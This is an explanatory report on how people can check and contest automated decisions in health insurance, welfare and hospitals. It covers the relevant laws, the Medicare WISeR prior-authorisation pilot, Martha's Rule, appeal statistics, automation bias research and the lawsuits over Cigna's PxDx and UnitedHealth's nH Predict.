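Patients who read their doctors' notes often find something they think is wrong. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*, surveyed patients at three US health systems that let patients read their notes. Of 22,889 patients who had read at least one note, 21 per cent reported a mistake, and 42 per cent of those called it serious, which is about 9 in every 100 readers. The reported mistakes included wrong diagnoses, wrong medication lists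 and notes about somebody else.

The survey is good evidence that readers find errors worth investigating, but it doesn't give the true error rate. Nobody checked the patients' reports against the facts, and only about 22 per cent of the patients invited took part. People who had found a mistake may have been keener to answer, but patients can't recognise every error, particularly in test results.

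Software now writes many clinical notes from recordings of consultations, which creates new kinds of mistake. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences of machine-written notes. They found invented material in 1.47 per cent of sentences and an omission rate of 3.45 per cent. If inventions were spread randomly across sentences, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36 per cent chance of containing at least one. The models tested are now several generations old, so current rates may well be lower.

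A patient reading a doctor's note can notice an invented allergy because it is on the page. An omission is harder to spot, so it helps to ask "What did you tell the doctor that isn't here?" as well as "Is this correct?" Mistakes in the note matter beyond the clinic because an insurer's model may later use it as evidence.

### The law in December 2026

People's legal rights to this information depend heavily on where they live and who makes the decision. The table covers the main laws relevant to hospitals, insurers, welfare offices and employers.

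| Law | What people must be told, or can ask for | Who may demand human review | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | That solely automated decisions take place; on request, their data and how the system used it | People subject to a serious, solely automated decision made for a contract or with their explicit consent | Decisions in which a human has a real say |
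| EU: AI Act | That an institution is using a high-risk system on them; on request, its role and the main elements of the decision | Nobody | Systems outside the high-risk list |
| EU: Platform Work Directive | How a platform's automated systems work; the reasons for decisions they make or support | People who work through a digital labour platform | Other workers |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Information about each significant, solely automated decision | Anyone subject to such a decision | Decisions with meaningful human involvement |
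| US: federal rules for employer health plans | Specific reasons for a refusal, the plan terms and any internal rule used | Anyone refused, through an appeal | Government plans and most church plans |
| US: Medicare Advantage rules | Specific reasons for a refusal | A clinician must review medical refusals without being asked; members may also appeal | People in other plans |
| California: Senate Bill 1120 | How the plan uses and oversees AI, in its written policies | A clinician must make medical refusals without being asked | Plans the state doesn't regulate, including employers' self-funded plans |
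| Colorado: AI act as passed in 2024 | That a system is in use; the main reasons for a refusal and the data behind it | Anyone refused, if review is technically feasible | Some insurers and, for certain duties, small businesses |

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people see the data an organisation holds about them, and Article 16 lets them demand corrections and fill in gaps. Both apply whether or not software made the decision, so in the EU the woman with the broken hip could get her address corrected even if a clerk had signed the refusal.

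Article 22 is narrower, covering only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation makes solely by automated means. It permits them only when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, people can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. If a law authorises the automation, as it might for a welfare office, their protection depends on the safeguards in that law. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so an organisation can fall under Article 22 even when somebody else uses its score.

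In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the court considered what counts as an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

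That last suggestion is close to a counterfactual, which Freiesleben and colleagues argue is not enough for contesting a decision. They say the GDPR arguably also entitles people to what-if access and information about disagreement between models. Their argument is reasonable, but the ruling doesn't go that far. The GDPR may also change. DLA Piper reported in summer 2026 that a separate proposal covering data and privacy was still going through the EU's legislative process.

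Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an institution relies on a high-risk system for a decision that seriously affects them. It also covers decisions in which the system only advised a human, which is an advantage over Article 22 of the GDPR. The high-risk list includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits and health care, creditworthiness, and risk and pricing in life and health insurance. It doesn't clearly include a private insurer's refusal to pay for a particular treatment.

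The rules for systems on this list start on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Legislators postponed them partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Systems built into medical devices have until 2 August 2028, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Article 86 isn't among the provisions postponed in the amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so it formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But it depends on a classification that doesn't apply until December 2027, so an institution could argue that it owes no explanations before then.

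If a private lender's system is in use before the December 2027 date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply for systems already in use by then. A welfare office could therefore install a system next spring and run it for three years before the Act required the office to explain the system's decisions.

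Article 14, which also applies to the listed systems from December 2027, requires designs that let staff understand, override and stop a system. It places a duty on developers and institutions, but it doesn't entitle the affected person to a review or guarantee that this oversight works.

The Platform Work Directive gives stronger rights to couriers and drivers who find work through apps. They can get an explanation of any decision that an automated system makes or supports, and they can ask for a review, with a written reply due within two weeks. A human must decide whether to suspend or close an account, and the worker must get written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

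**United Kingdom.** The 2025 Act replaced the UK's version of Article 22 in February 2026. Organisations can now automate significant decisions more freely, although tighter limits remain for health and other sensitive data. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These protections apply only when a decision has no "meaningful human involvement", so an organisation has an incentive to describe a cursory check as meaningful.

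The **United States** has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. When a private employer's health plan refuses a claim, the member can usually ask for free copies of every relevant document. The person who hears an appeal can't be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. The rules don't require the plan to say whether it used AI. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's insurance for older people, insurers must decide medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances. Since January 2026, several kinds of federally regulated insurer have had to give a specific reason when they refuse prior authorisation for anything other than drugs.

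US patients can ask a hospital to correct its records under HIPAA, a federal privacy law. The hospital can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, and the patient can then add a statement of disagreement.

Since 2025, California law has barred health plans from letting AI alone refuse care as medically unnecessary. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have passed related laws. Congress was considering AI legislation when KFF published *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* in May 2026, so the rules may change further.

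Colorado's 2024 act came closest to covering everything a person needs to contest a decision: notice, reasons, a chance to correct the data and an appeal. But the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, before anyone could use it. Anyone relying on the act would need to check which version now applies.

### Gaming and trade secrets

Institutions have two main reasons for keeping explanations short. People who know how a system works may change their behaviour just to satisfy it, and competitors may learn how to copy it.

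Huang and Grote take gaming seriously. They add that well-off people are better placed to do it, so openness could widen inequality. The risk depends on what the institution discloses. Telling the woman that her file lists a nursing home doesn't let her invent a different history, because the insurer can ask for proof of address. Secrecy wouldn't have stopped the welfare office's claimants from sending useless applications, because they had learned to do so from the cuts alone. Secrecy is easier to defend in fraud detection, where a dishonest person who knows the exact threshold can work out how much to claim without attracting attention. Even there, the institution can show people their own data.

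What-if access is a more serious threat to trade secrets because someone who could query a model without limit might reconstruct it. But a person checking a refusal needs far fewer queries, and the institution could restrict those queries to changes in that person's own record. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court ruled that trade secrecy does not automatically defeat access. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

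Cost is a stronger objection. A small institution may not have the money to train extra models, answer queries and read new evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an institution can't support people who want to contest its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate those decisions. That seems right for decisions about rehabilitation or rent money. For minor decisions, it may be enough to give people their data and a named contact.

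### What a usable notice contains

A notice should help someone check a decision without first having to learn how the model works. For the woman with the broken hip, it might contain the following:

| Part | What the insurer writes |
|---|---|
| The decision | We have refused four weeks of inpatient rehabilitation. The refusal takes effect on 14 December. |
| Who decided | Software estimated your chance of recovery. No clinician has examined your case. |
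| The rule | We approve patients with more than a 50 per cent chance of walking unaided. Our estimate for you is 42 per cent. |
| The data | You lived in a nursing home before your fall (source: hospital discharge form, 2 December). [The other facts follow in the same form, each with a space for corrections.] |
| What we did not consider | Your progress since the operation, help at home, or your physiotherapist's opinion. You can send us any of these. |
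| How certain we are | We tested 100 comparable models. Of these, 35 would have approved you. |
| Checking a correction | Call this number and we will tell you whether a changed fact would alter the result. |
| Contesting the decision | How to object, by when, who will review it and where to get free help. |

The source beside each fact matters because the woman may need to correct the hospital's form as well as the insurer's copy. If she corrects only the copy, the next update could bring the mistake back. Advice about how to qualify next time belongs on a separate page, because a person with a good case may otherwise take it as confirmation that the refusal was right.

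The notice also has to reach people who never applied for anything. The hospital with 200 nursing places could write to the patients it ranked but didn't select, or at least post the ranking rule where patients will see it and let anyone ask for their score.

Before sending a notice to thousands of people, the insurer can test it cheaply by giving volunteers an invented life history and a refusal letter with one wrong fact in it, then counting how many find the mistake. If most of them miss it, the letter needs rewriting.

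## Opening a route for objections that people can use in time

The woman with the broken hip has read her refusal letter and found the mistake about the nursing home. She is still in hospital and needs four weeks of rehabilitation. If the insurer takes a month to decide her appeal, she will wait about as long for the decision as the treatment itself would have taken.

Whoever designs the route for her objection has six choices to make.

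| Choice | Reason to be generous | Reason to set limits |
|---|---|---|
| Who may object | The people worst affected may be too ill, young or frightened to do it themselves | A relative or clinic may want something the patient doesn't |
| By what means | Some people can't use a website, and others can't hold on the telephone for an hour | Staff lose track of objections that arrive in five different places |
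| With what help | An adviser knows which fact will change the decision | Advisers cost money |
| By what deadline | People need time to gather evidence, then a quick answer | A hurried reviewer misses things |
| What happens meanwhile | Stopping a treatment or payment can do harm that no later reversal repairs | The institution may never get its money back from people who lose |
| Whether to review some decisions unasked | It reaches people who would never object | Reviewers spend time on decisions nobody disputes |

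### A 72-hour deadline in Medicare

Traditional Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, used to require prior authorisation for only a short list of treatments. In January 2026 the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), lengthened the list in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), doctors in these states who want to be sure that Medicare will pay for any of 13 kinds of service, such as steroid injections in the spine, must ask for approval first. Private technology companies use AI to help assess the requests.

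The companies are supposed to answer within 72 hours. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot and in September published about 1,000 pages showing that many requests took longer. One went unanswered for 83 days. Doctors and clinic staff in Ohio described patients crying in pain while waiting for an answer.

In October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) published over 800 more pages of records in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*. The records include warnings that CMS sent to four of the six companies in the pilot's first three months. Hanson describes these warnings in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. CMS had learned that Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters, and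 told the company that it might lack adequate processes for handling complaints. Virtix Health, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters. Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had dealt with most of the causes. Zyter blamed a late start and technical faults, which it said had not affected the clinical reviews.

Appeals usually begin with a refusal, so a patient whose request has gone unanswered has nothing to appeal against. A designer can fix this by specifying what happens when a company misses the deadline. The late request could be approved automatically or sent to a different reviewer. Automatic approval is faster and would make the company answer for its delay, but Medicare would then pay for some treatments that don't help, and CMS chose these services because it suspected waste. A slow company would also have a reason to refuse all its pending requests just before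 the 72-hour deadline. Sending late requests to a different reviewer takes longer but avoids both problems.

Innovaccer, the Ohio company, did plan to approve requests automatically. About a month before launch, it told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was ready. But automatic approval doesn't help people until they receive it, and one respondent in the March feedback had still been waiting more than six weeks for a tracking number and was having to cancel operations.

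The letters don't show how individual patients fared, as Hanson points out, or that any of them lost care they needed. The complaints come from clinics that earn money from the procedures. A survey of 16 Washington hospitals has the same limitation. It found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take about two weeks. The evidence of delay is much firmer because a lot of it comes from CMS itself.

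### What a company earns from a refusal

The companies in WISeR earn a share of the money Medicare saves when it doesn't pay for a treatment. The share can be as high as 20 per cent, according to EFF's complaint, which Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) summarises. If a patient wins on appeal, the company loses its payment for that case.

Suppose a company keeps 20 per cent of the money saved by refusing requests, and it wrongly refuses 100 requests for a $5,000 procedure. It earns $100,000 if nobody appeals, $50,000 if half the patients appeal and win, and nothing if it approves all the requests. Each wrongly refused patient who gives up is worth $1,000 to the company, so it gains from unexplained refusals and unanswered telephones even if nobody intends to discourage appeals.

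Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. We can't tell from those figures how many refusals were wrong, since a programme aimed at wasteful treatment should refuse more requests than most programmes do.

CMS gives the companies quality scores for speed and accuracy, but EFF found that a low score reduces payment by only 5 to 10 per cent. Whether that is enough depends on how much a company earns from its mistakes. Let *R* be its income from correct refusals and *W* its income from wrong refusals that stand. If the wrong ones lower its score and cost it 10 per cent of everything, it is still better off when:

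0.9 × (*R* + *W*) > *R*, which means *W* > *R* ÷ 9

With a 10 per cent cut, a company that earned $900,000 from correct refusals would still gain from wrong ones if they brought in more than $100,000. With a 5 per cent cut, they would need to bring in only about $47,000. The penalty can therefore discourage a company from making a few wrong refusals but fail to discourage it from making many.

CMS can pressure the companies in other ways. It threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments, and Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS required a corrective action plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour deadline. But CMS must notice a problem and decide to act before it can use these measures, whereas the companies earn their share of each refusal automatically.

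A fine for each reversed refusal could remove the company's gain, but it would have to be large. If only one wronged patient in ten appeals and wins, the company keeps $1,000 from each of the other nine, so the fine for the tenth case would have to be $9,000. Paying the company for its review work, whatever it decides, is simpler. Medicare already pays the regional contractors that process its ordinary claims this way.

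CMS's main answer to its critics is that appropriately licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay. Patients don't have to request this review, which is an advantage for those who would never appeal. EFF replies that AI recommendations often sway the people who check them. The review also covers only refusals, so it doesn't help a patient whose request is still in the queue.

The pilot may not last in its present form. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal it, but the temporary law that funds it expires on 11 December 2026. If the pilot survives and expands, its 72-hour deadline will matter more. A CMS planning document from June 2025 considered adding services that need more urgent decisions, including cancer treatment and air ambulances.

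### An urgent call in an English hospital

English hospitals have a much faster route for a different kind of objection. Under Martha's Rule, patients and families can call for a rapid review by a different team if they think that someone is getting worse and that staff aren't responding. Staff can also call for a review. The rule is named after Martha Mills, whose death helped to prompt it.

The caller only needs to be worried. They don't need a decision letter, a form or an argument, so they can also use the route when the problem is that nobody has done anything.

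NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) counts 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026:

| What the review found | Calls |
|---|---|
| Deterioration, and the patient moved to intensive or specialist care | 574 |
| Deterioration, and staff changed the treatment in another way | 1,930 |
| Deterioration, but staff only gave advice | 1,832 |
| No acute deterioration | 9,145 |

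Nearly one call in five changed the care of a deteriorating patient. Many of the other callers also had a reason to ring, including 494 with a medication problem or delay and 392 whose tests were late.

Hospitals already use early warning scores, which combine measurements such as heart rate and temperature, to detect patients who are getting worse. From June 2025, NHS England recorded whether the score would have raised the alarm without a call from a relative, a nurse or the patient. Staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration, and in 1,816 of them it was too low to trigger a review. In 1,248 of those cases, the patient then moved to another level of care or had their treatment changed, so the caller had noticed something that the score had not detected.

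Ward staff might have caught some of these cases a few hours later, and NHS England warns against using the figures to compare the two methods. The figures also leave out patients who deteriorated without anyone calling. Even so, 1,248 changes to care is a large number for patients whose scores gave no cause for alarm.

The figures are useful for deciding who may object. Families made 72 per cent of all calls and patients only 14 per cent. Of the 323 deterioration calls about people aged 18 or under, families made 280, staff made 43 and patients made none, so a rule that let only the patient object would have blocked all 323.

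Hospitals are also supposed to ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse. Their answers prompted 448 of the deterioration calls in the same ten months, and 80 per cent of those calls led to a change in care. A welfare office could similarly ring claimants before a large cut and ask whether anything on their file looks wrong.

Hospitals have received few calls under Martha's Rule, despite the worry that an easy route would bring in too many. In March 2026, 216 hospital sites reported 1,180 calls, or five to six each, while the whole country has about 1.5 million admissions a month. The government extended the rule to all maternity services in June, and Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports that it will reach every accident and emergency department by March 2028. Those departments may receive more calls.

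An insurer couldn't copy all of this. A hospital team can examine the patient at the bedside, while an insurer's reviewer may have to wait for records. The hospital team also doesn't gain financially from turning the caller away. But an insurer could offer an urgent telephone line for refusals that take effect within days, and let people such as the patient's daughter or physiotherapist call it.

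### Why half of refused patients don't appeal

In the United States, most privately insured people already have a legal right to appeal a refusal of coverage. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, published in June 2026, surveyed 4,589 privately insured adults of working age. One in five said that in the past year an insurer had refused to cover care a doctor recommended for them or a family member. Only about half of these people appealed.

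Many of those who didn't appeal doubted that it would make a difference. Many also weren't sure they had the right to appeal or didn't know whom to contact.

An institution can deal with the last two by stating the right to appeal and giving one telephone number at the top of the letter, but callers have to be able to reach someone. A woman in one of the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups described being passed back and forth between people who took days to return her messages.

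People who doubted that an appeal would help may have been too pessimistic. Of those who appealed a refusal of prior authorisation, 30 per cent got the recommended care and another 25 per cent got an alternative. These figures are rough, because they rely on people's memories and fewer than 15 per cent of those invited took part, even in the most responsive sample. People with strong cases are also probably more likely to appeal, so those who didn't might have had less success. Still, an insurer could print its own appeal success rate in the refusal letter and let patients judge their chances.

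Outside help can make up for a confusing process. Thirty-one states and the District of Columbia have consumer assistance programmes that explain people's rights and help them with disputes, although federal grants for these have ended. Connecticut's programme recovered $4.3 million for patients in 2021. This suggests that many of them had good cases, though it doesn't show how much they would have recovered on their own.

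Other patients can't get independent outside review because of the reason the insurer gave for refusing their claim. Federal rules limit this review to refusals based on medical necessity, which are only 5 per cent of the total, according to a study the Commonwealth Fund cites. A patient refused over a missing form may have an equally good case but nobody outside the company to take it to. The Commonwealth Fund recommends opening outside review to every kind of refusal.

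### Who bears the cost of waiting

Nearly 80 per cent of the people who had received a decision on a prior authorisation appeal had waited at least two weeks for it. For appeals over bills, more than 60 per cent had waited a month or longer. Some focus group members said their clinic had threatened to send the unpaid bill to debt collectors while they waited. One man in his thirties paid the bill because he was afraid for his credit record.

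Freezing debt collection during an appeal would have protected him and only delayed the clinic. It is harder to decide whether an institution should keep paying a benefit or providing a treatment it thinks somebody shouldn't have.

Suppose a welfare office wants to cut a claimant's payment by $80 a week, and appeals take three weeks. If it keeps paying and she loses, it may be out of pocket by $240. If it cuts the payment and she wins, she will get the $240 back, but by then she may have missed her rent and faced $1,500 in fees and moving costs. Let *q* be the chance that her objection is right. Continuing the payment does less expected harm when:

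*q* × 1,500 > (1 − *q*) × 240

This holds whenever *q* is above about 14 per cent, so the office should keep paying even if five in six objections fail. But if it demands the $240 back from everyone who loses, claimants with good cases and no savings may not dare to appeal.

Continuing payment during an appeal rewards people who object only to get three more weeks of payments, and the best way to limit this is to decide appeals faster. If an appeal took three days, the same claimant would gain about $34 by stalling.

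Treatment that hasn't started is a harder case, because paying for it during the appeal gives the patient everything she asked for. The insurer could pay for the woman's first week of rehabilitation and use the time to check where she was living before her fall. It would also see whether she was making progress, which is better evidence than its model had.

### Appeals written with AI

Many people who might have given up on an appeal because of the paperwork can now get help from AI. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) presents AI as a way for patients to fight back against insurers that use it to deny care. A chatbot can turn a refusal letter and a few medical notes into a formal appeal within minutes, which matters most to people who write badly, speak another language or are ill.

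Reviewers may receive more appeals than they can read. Suppose an insurer refuses 2,000 requests a week, half of the patients appeal, and its reviewers can decide 1,100 appeals a week. They keep up easily, because only 1,000 appeals arrive. If AI raises the share who appeal from 50 to 60 per cent, 1,200 arrive each week and the backlog grows by 100 a week. After a year it stands at 5,200, and a new appeal waits nearly five weeks. This modest rise in appeals makes the route useless to anyone who needs an answer within a month, including people with the strongest cases.

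Making appeals harder, for example with a fee or extra identity checks, would mostly drive away the people who had only just managed to appeal. The insurer would do better to ask only which fact is wrong, what the right one is, and which document shows it. A polished ten-page letter would then have no advantage over one sentence and a photograph of a tenancy agreement. Asking for documents also protects reviewers against facts that a chatbot has made up.

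If 300 appeals dispute the same rule, one reviewer can consider the rule once and apply the decision to all of them. If the queue still keeps growing, the insurer needs more reviewers or fewer refusals. Some of the extra appeals will come from people with good cases who used to give up, so the insurer shouldn't treat the whole increase as a nuisance.

### Being heard and getting the right answer

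Psychologists and lawyers who study procedural justice look at how authorities treat people as well as what they decide. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws on Tom Tyler, a leading researcher in the field. People are more willing to accept a decision, even one that goes against them, if they get an explanation they can follow and feel that the authority is neutral, respects them and has listened to them.

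Abiri argues from this that a system can make accurate decisions and still lack legitimacy, which Abiri defines as a widespread belief among the people it governs that it has the right to govern them. Abiri's proposed remedies include an impartial second review, with published timelines and the power to correct rules as well as outcomes.

If a fair hearing makes people more willing to accept an unfavourable decision, it will also make some of them more willing to accept a wrong one. Imagine two welfare offices that each hear appeals from 100 wrongly refused claimants. The first gives everybody a patient interview, reverses 10 refusals and leaves 80 people satisfied. The second uses a curt form, reverses 60 refusals and leaves 40 people satisfied. A manager who looked only at satisfaction would copy the first office, where at least 70 people left satisfied but without the money they were owed.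 Those people are also less likely to take their cases further.

Courtesy still matters, because people who expect contempt don't appeal at all, and a claimant who feels at ease may mention the fact that decides her case. Being heard also has value in itself. Some 3,360 of the calls under Martha's Rule were about communication, and a family that learns what is happening benefits even if the treatment stays the same. But the office needs separate evidence that its decisions were right. A satisfaction survey can't provide that, and it usually misses the people who gave up before the interview.

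### Scoring a route before launch

An institution can also assess its route for objections before anybody depends on it. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Contestability Assessment Scale for this. Assessors rate a system on eight properties, divide each rating by its maximum, multiply by a weight and add up the results to get a score from 0 to 1.

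| Property | Weight | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| How explainable the model is | 0.30 | 1 of 2 |
| Who may contest | 0.12 | 1 of 2 |
| Records that allow a decision to be traced | 0.12 | 6 of 10 |
| Safeguards against retaliation or harm | 0.12 | 1 of 1 |
| Whether the system changes after objections | 0.10 | 1 of 2 |
| Audits | 0.10 | 1 of 2 |
| How easy it is to contest | 0.07 | 2 of 10 |
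| Users' rating of the explanations | 0.07 | 25 of 50 |

The example, a system that helps radiologists read chest X-rays, scores 0.551. Clinicians can challenge its results but patients can't, and nobody tells patients they have any right to. Moreira and colleagues estimate that the most feasible improvements, which include a formal appeals process and patient education, would raise the score to 0.622. They estimate 0.927 for a more ambitious package, but that total includes full marks for who may contest, although they list a rating of 1 out of 2. Using the listed rating gives 0.867.

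The scale helps a project team consider eight properties it might otherwise forget and see where a design is weakest. The total is much less useful. The institution rates itself, and Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and may not suit every field. Adding up the scores also lets a high score on one property offset a low score on another. A system that nobody could contest would score zero for who may contest and for ease, but with full marks elsewhere it would still reach 0.81, far above the hospital. However well a decision is explained, affected people can't get it corrected if they have no way to object, so an institution should set a minimum for each property and ignore the total.

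The score gives almost no weight to speed. A defined timeline for resolving objections is one of ten items under ease, so it adds only 0.007, and a system gets that even if nobody keeps to the timeline. WISeR's 72-hour standard is also a defined timeline. Before launch, the insurer could learn more by asking a few patients to object from their hospital beds on an ordinary Friday afternoon and timing how long they wait for a call back from someone who can change the decision.

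## Reviewing objections so that errors are found and fixed

Suppose a reviewer from the insurer rings the woman with the broken hip on Monday morning. He has her file open, with the estimate of 42 per cent at the top and an "uphold" button underneath. His working conditions affect whether he can help her as much as his skill does.

The reviewer needs time and evidence that the model didn't use. If the insurer expects ten decisions an hour, he has six minutes for each, and reaching a physiotherapist by telephone can take longer than that. If he only rereads the file, he will see the same wrong entry about the nursing home and agree with the model, and his agreement will be mistaken for a second opinion. The file doesn't include the patient's tenancy agreement or the ten steps she took with a walking frame, so he has to ask for this evidence.

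The reviewer should be someone who neither made the first decision nor works for the person who did. He also needs the power to approve the patient's rehabilitation against the model's estimate. An insurer whose manual grants this power can still take it away in practice, for instance by counting every reversal against him at his annual appraisal.

### Why reviewers agree with the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. It can lead to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. The reviewer makes an error of commission if he upholds the refusal despite having the physiotherapist's note in front of him, and an error of omission if he never asks where the woman lived because nothing on his screen prompted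 him to.

The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The researchers invented the product and chose its error rate, so the experiment can't show how often wrong suggestions mislead radiologists in a real clinic.

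*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used an AI adviser. The adviser made actively harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 of them ended up in the final record. In 118 other cases, a risk in the clinician's first notes was completely gone from the final record. The adviser may therefore have done more good than harm, although these counts don't show what happened to the patients.

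Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could lead them to overrule the model when it is right. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial, experts looked at 1,000 pieces of AI advice that had come with a red alert. They rated 92 per cent of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5 per cent of the encounters, and the experts judged the clinicians' decisions justified in 28.4 per cent. A high rate of overruling the model therefore doesn't show that an insurer's reviewers overrule it in the right cases.

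Reviewers need help telling good advice from bad. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one kind of help in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. One randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

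This remedy could miss errors in the file itself. Three more models would all read that the woman lived in a nursing home, and the light could well be green. Longer explanations may not help either. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, and people defer more when advice is harder to check. Putting the ward's telephone number next to each fact that came from the hospital would probably help the reviewer more than another paragraph about the model.

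### What the human is there for

Lawmakers often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites Ben Green's count of more than forty government policies that do so. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green argues that people often can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies then provide false comfort and make a faulty system easier to defend. He wants to move the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. For the insurer, that could mean putting 50 files with known mistakes into the reviewers' queue before launch and counting how many mistakes they catch.

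Crootof and colleagues call the underlying error the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers notice something the machine does badly and add a person who does it well, assuming the combined system will have the strengths of both. But a reviewer who has six minutes and can already see the model's answer may be less thoughtful than a doctor at the bedside and less consistent than software.

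The paper also points out that a human reviewer may be there to correct errors, justify the decision, treat the patient with dignity, take the blame, slow things down or simply keep a job that software could do. These roles need different working conditions. A reviewer who has to find errors needs the evidence and the time to read it, which a reviewer who is only there to sign the decision and take the blame doesn't need. An insurer that advertises "human review" should therefore say which role its reviewers have. The paper is a legal analysis, so it can't show how well each role works in practice, but that question is central to two American lawsuits.

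### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In two months of 2022, doctors at the insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 requests for payment and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records that ProPublica examined with The Capitol Forum. That is about 100 hours of work. Spending five minutes on each request would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full-time for the two months.

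Cigna's system, PxDx, holds a list of the tests and procedures that the company accepts for each diagnosis. It flags requests that don't match, and former employees said doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening a patient's file. One said that signing 50 took ten seconds. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment, and that patients don't miss out on care because the reviews take place after treatment.

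Alan Muney, a former executive who helped to create the system, defended it on grounds of cost. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal can cost a few hundred dollars to process, about the price of many of the tests on the list. That is a good reason to pay small claims without a review, but a weaker reason to refuse them without one, because the patient then has to pay. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal, so the batch signature was probably the only human review the other 95 per cent would get.

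Patients sued Cigna in 2023. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found no genuine dispute that three of the six named patients had never had their insurance claims reviewed through PxDx, and it removed them from the parts of the case about the system (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The other three could continue with at least some of their legal claims. Cigna had argued that its doctors made the decisions, as its health plans promised, because they used the system. The judge rejected this reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025).

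The judge was interpreting the plan's wording and had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true. He did not find that Cigna's doctors had behaved as alleged. In its reply to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied even that PxDx is an "algorithm". The two sides were still questioning witnesses in August, when they filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposing a 29 October deadline for the patients to ask the court to let them represent everyone affected.

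### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The other lawsuit concerns people who needed care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used a tool called nH Predict to help plan that care. Patients and their families allege that the company used it in place of doctors to refuse coverage, and that the company knew the tool had a 90 per cent error rate. Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026) attributes that figure to the complaint, and no court has endorsed it.

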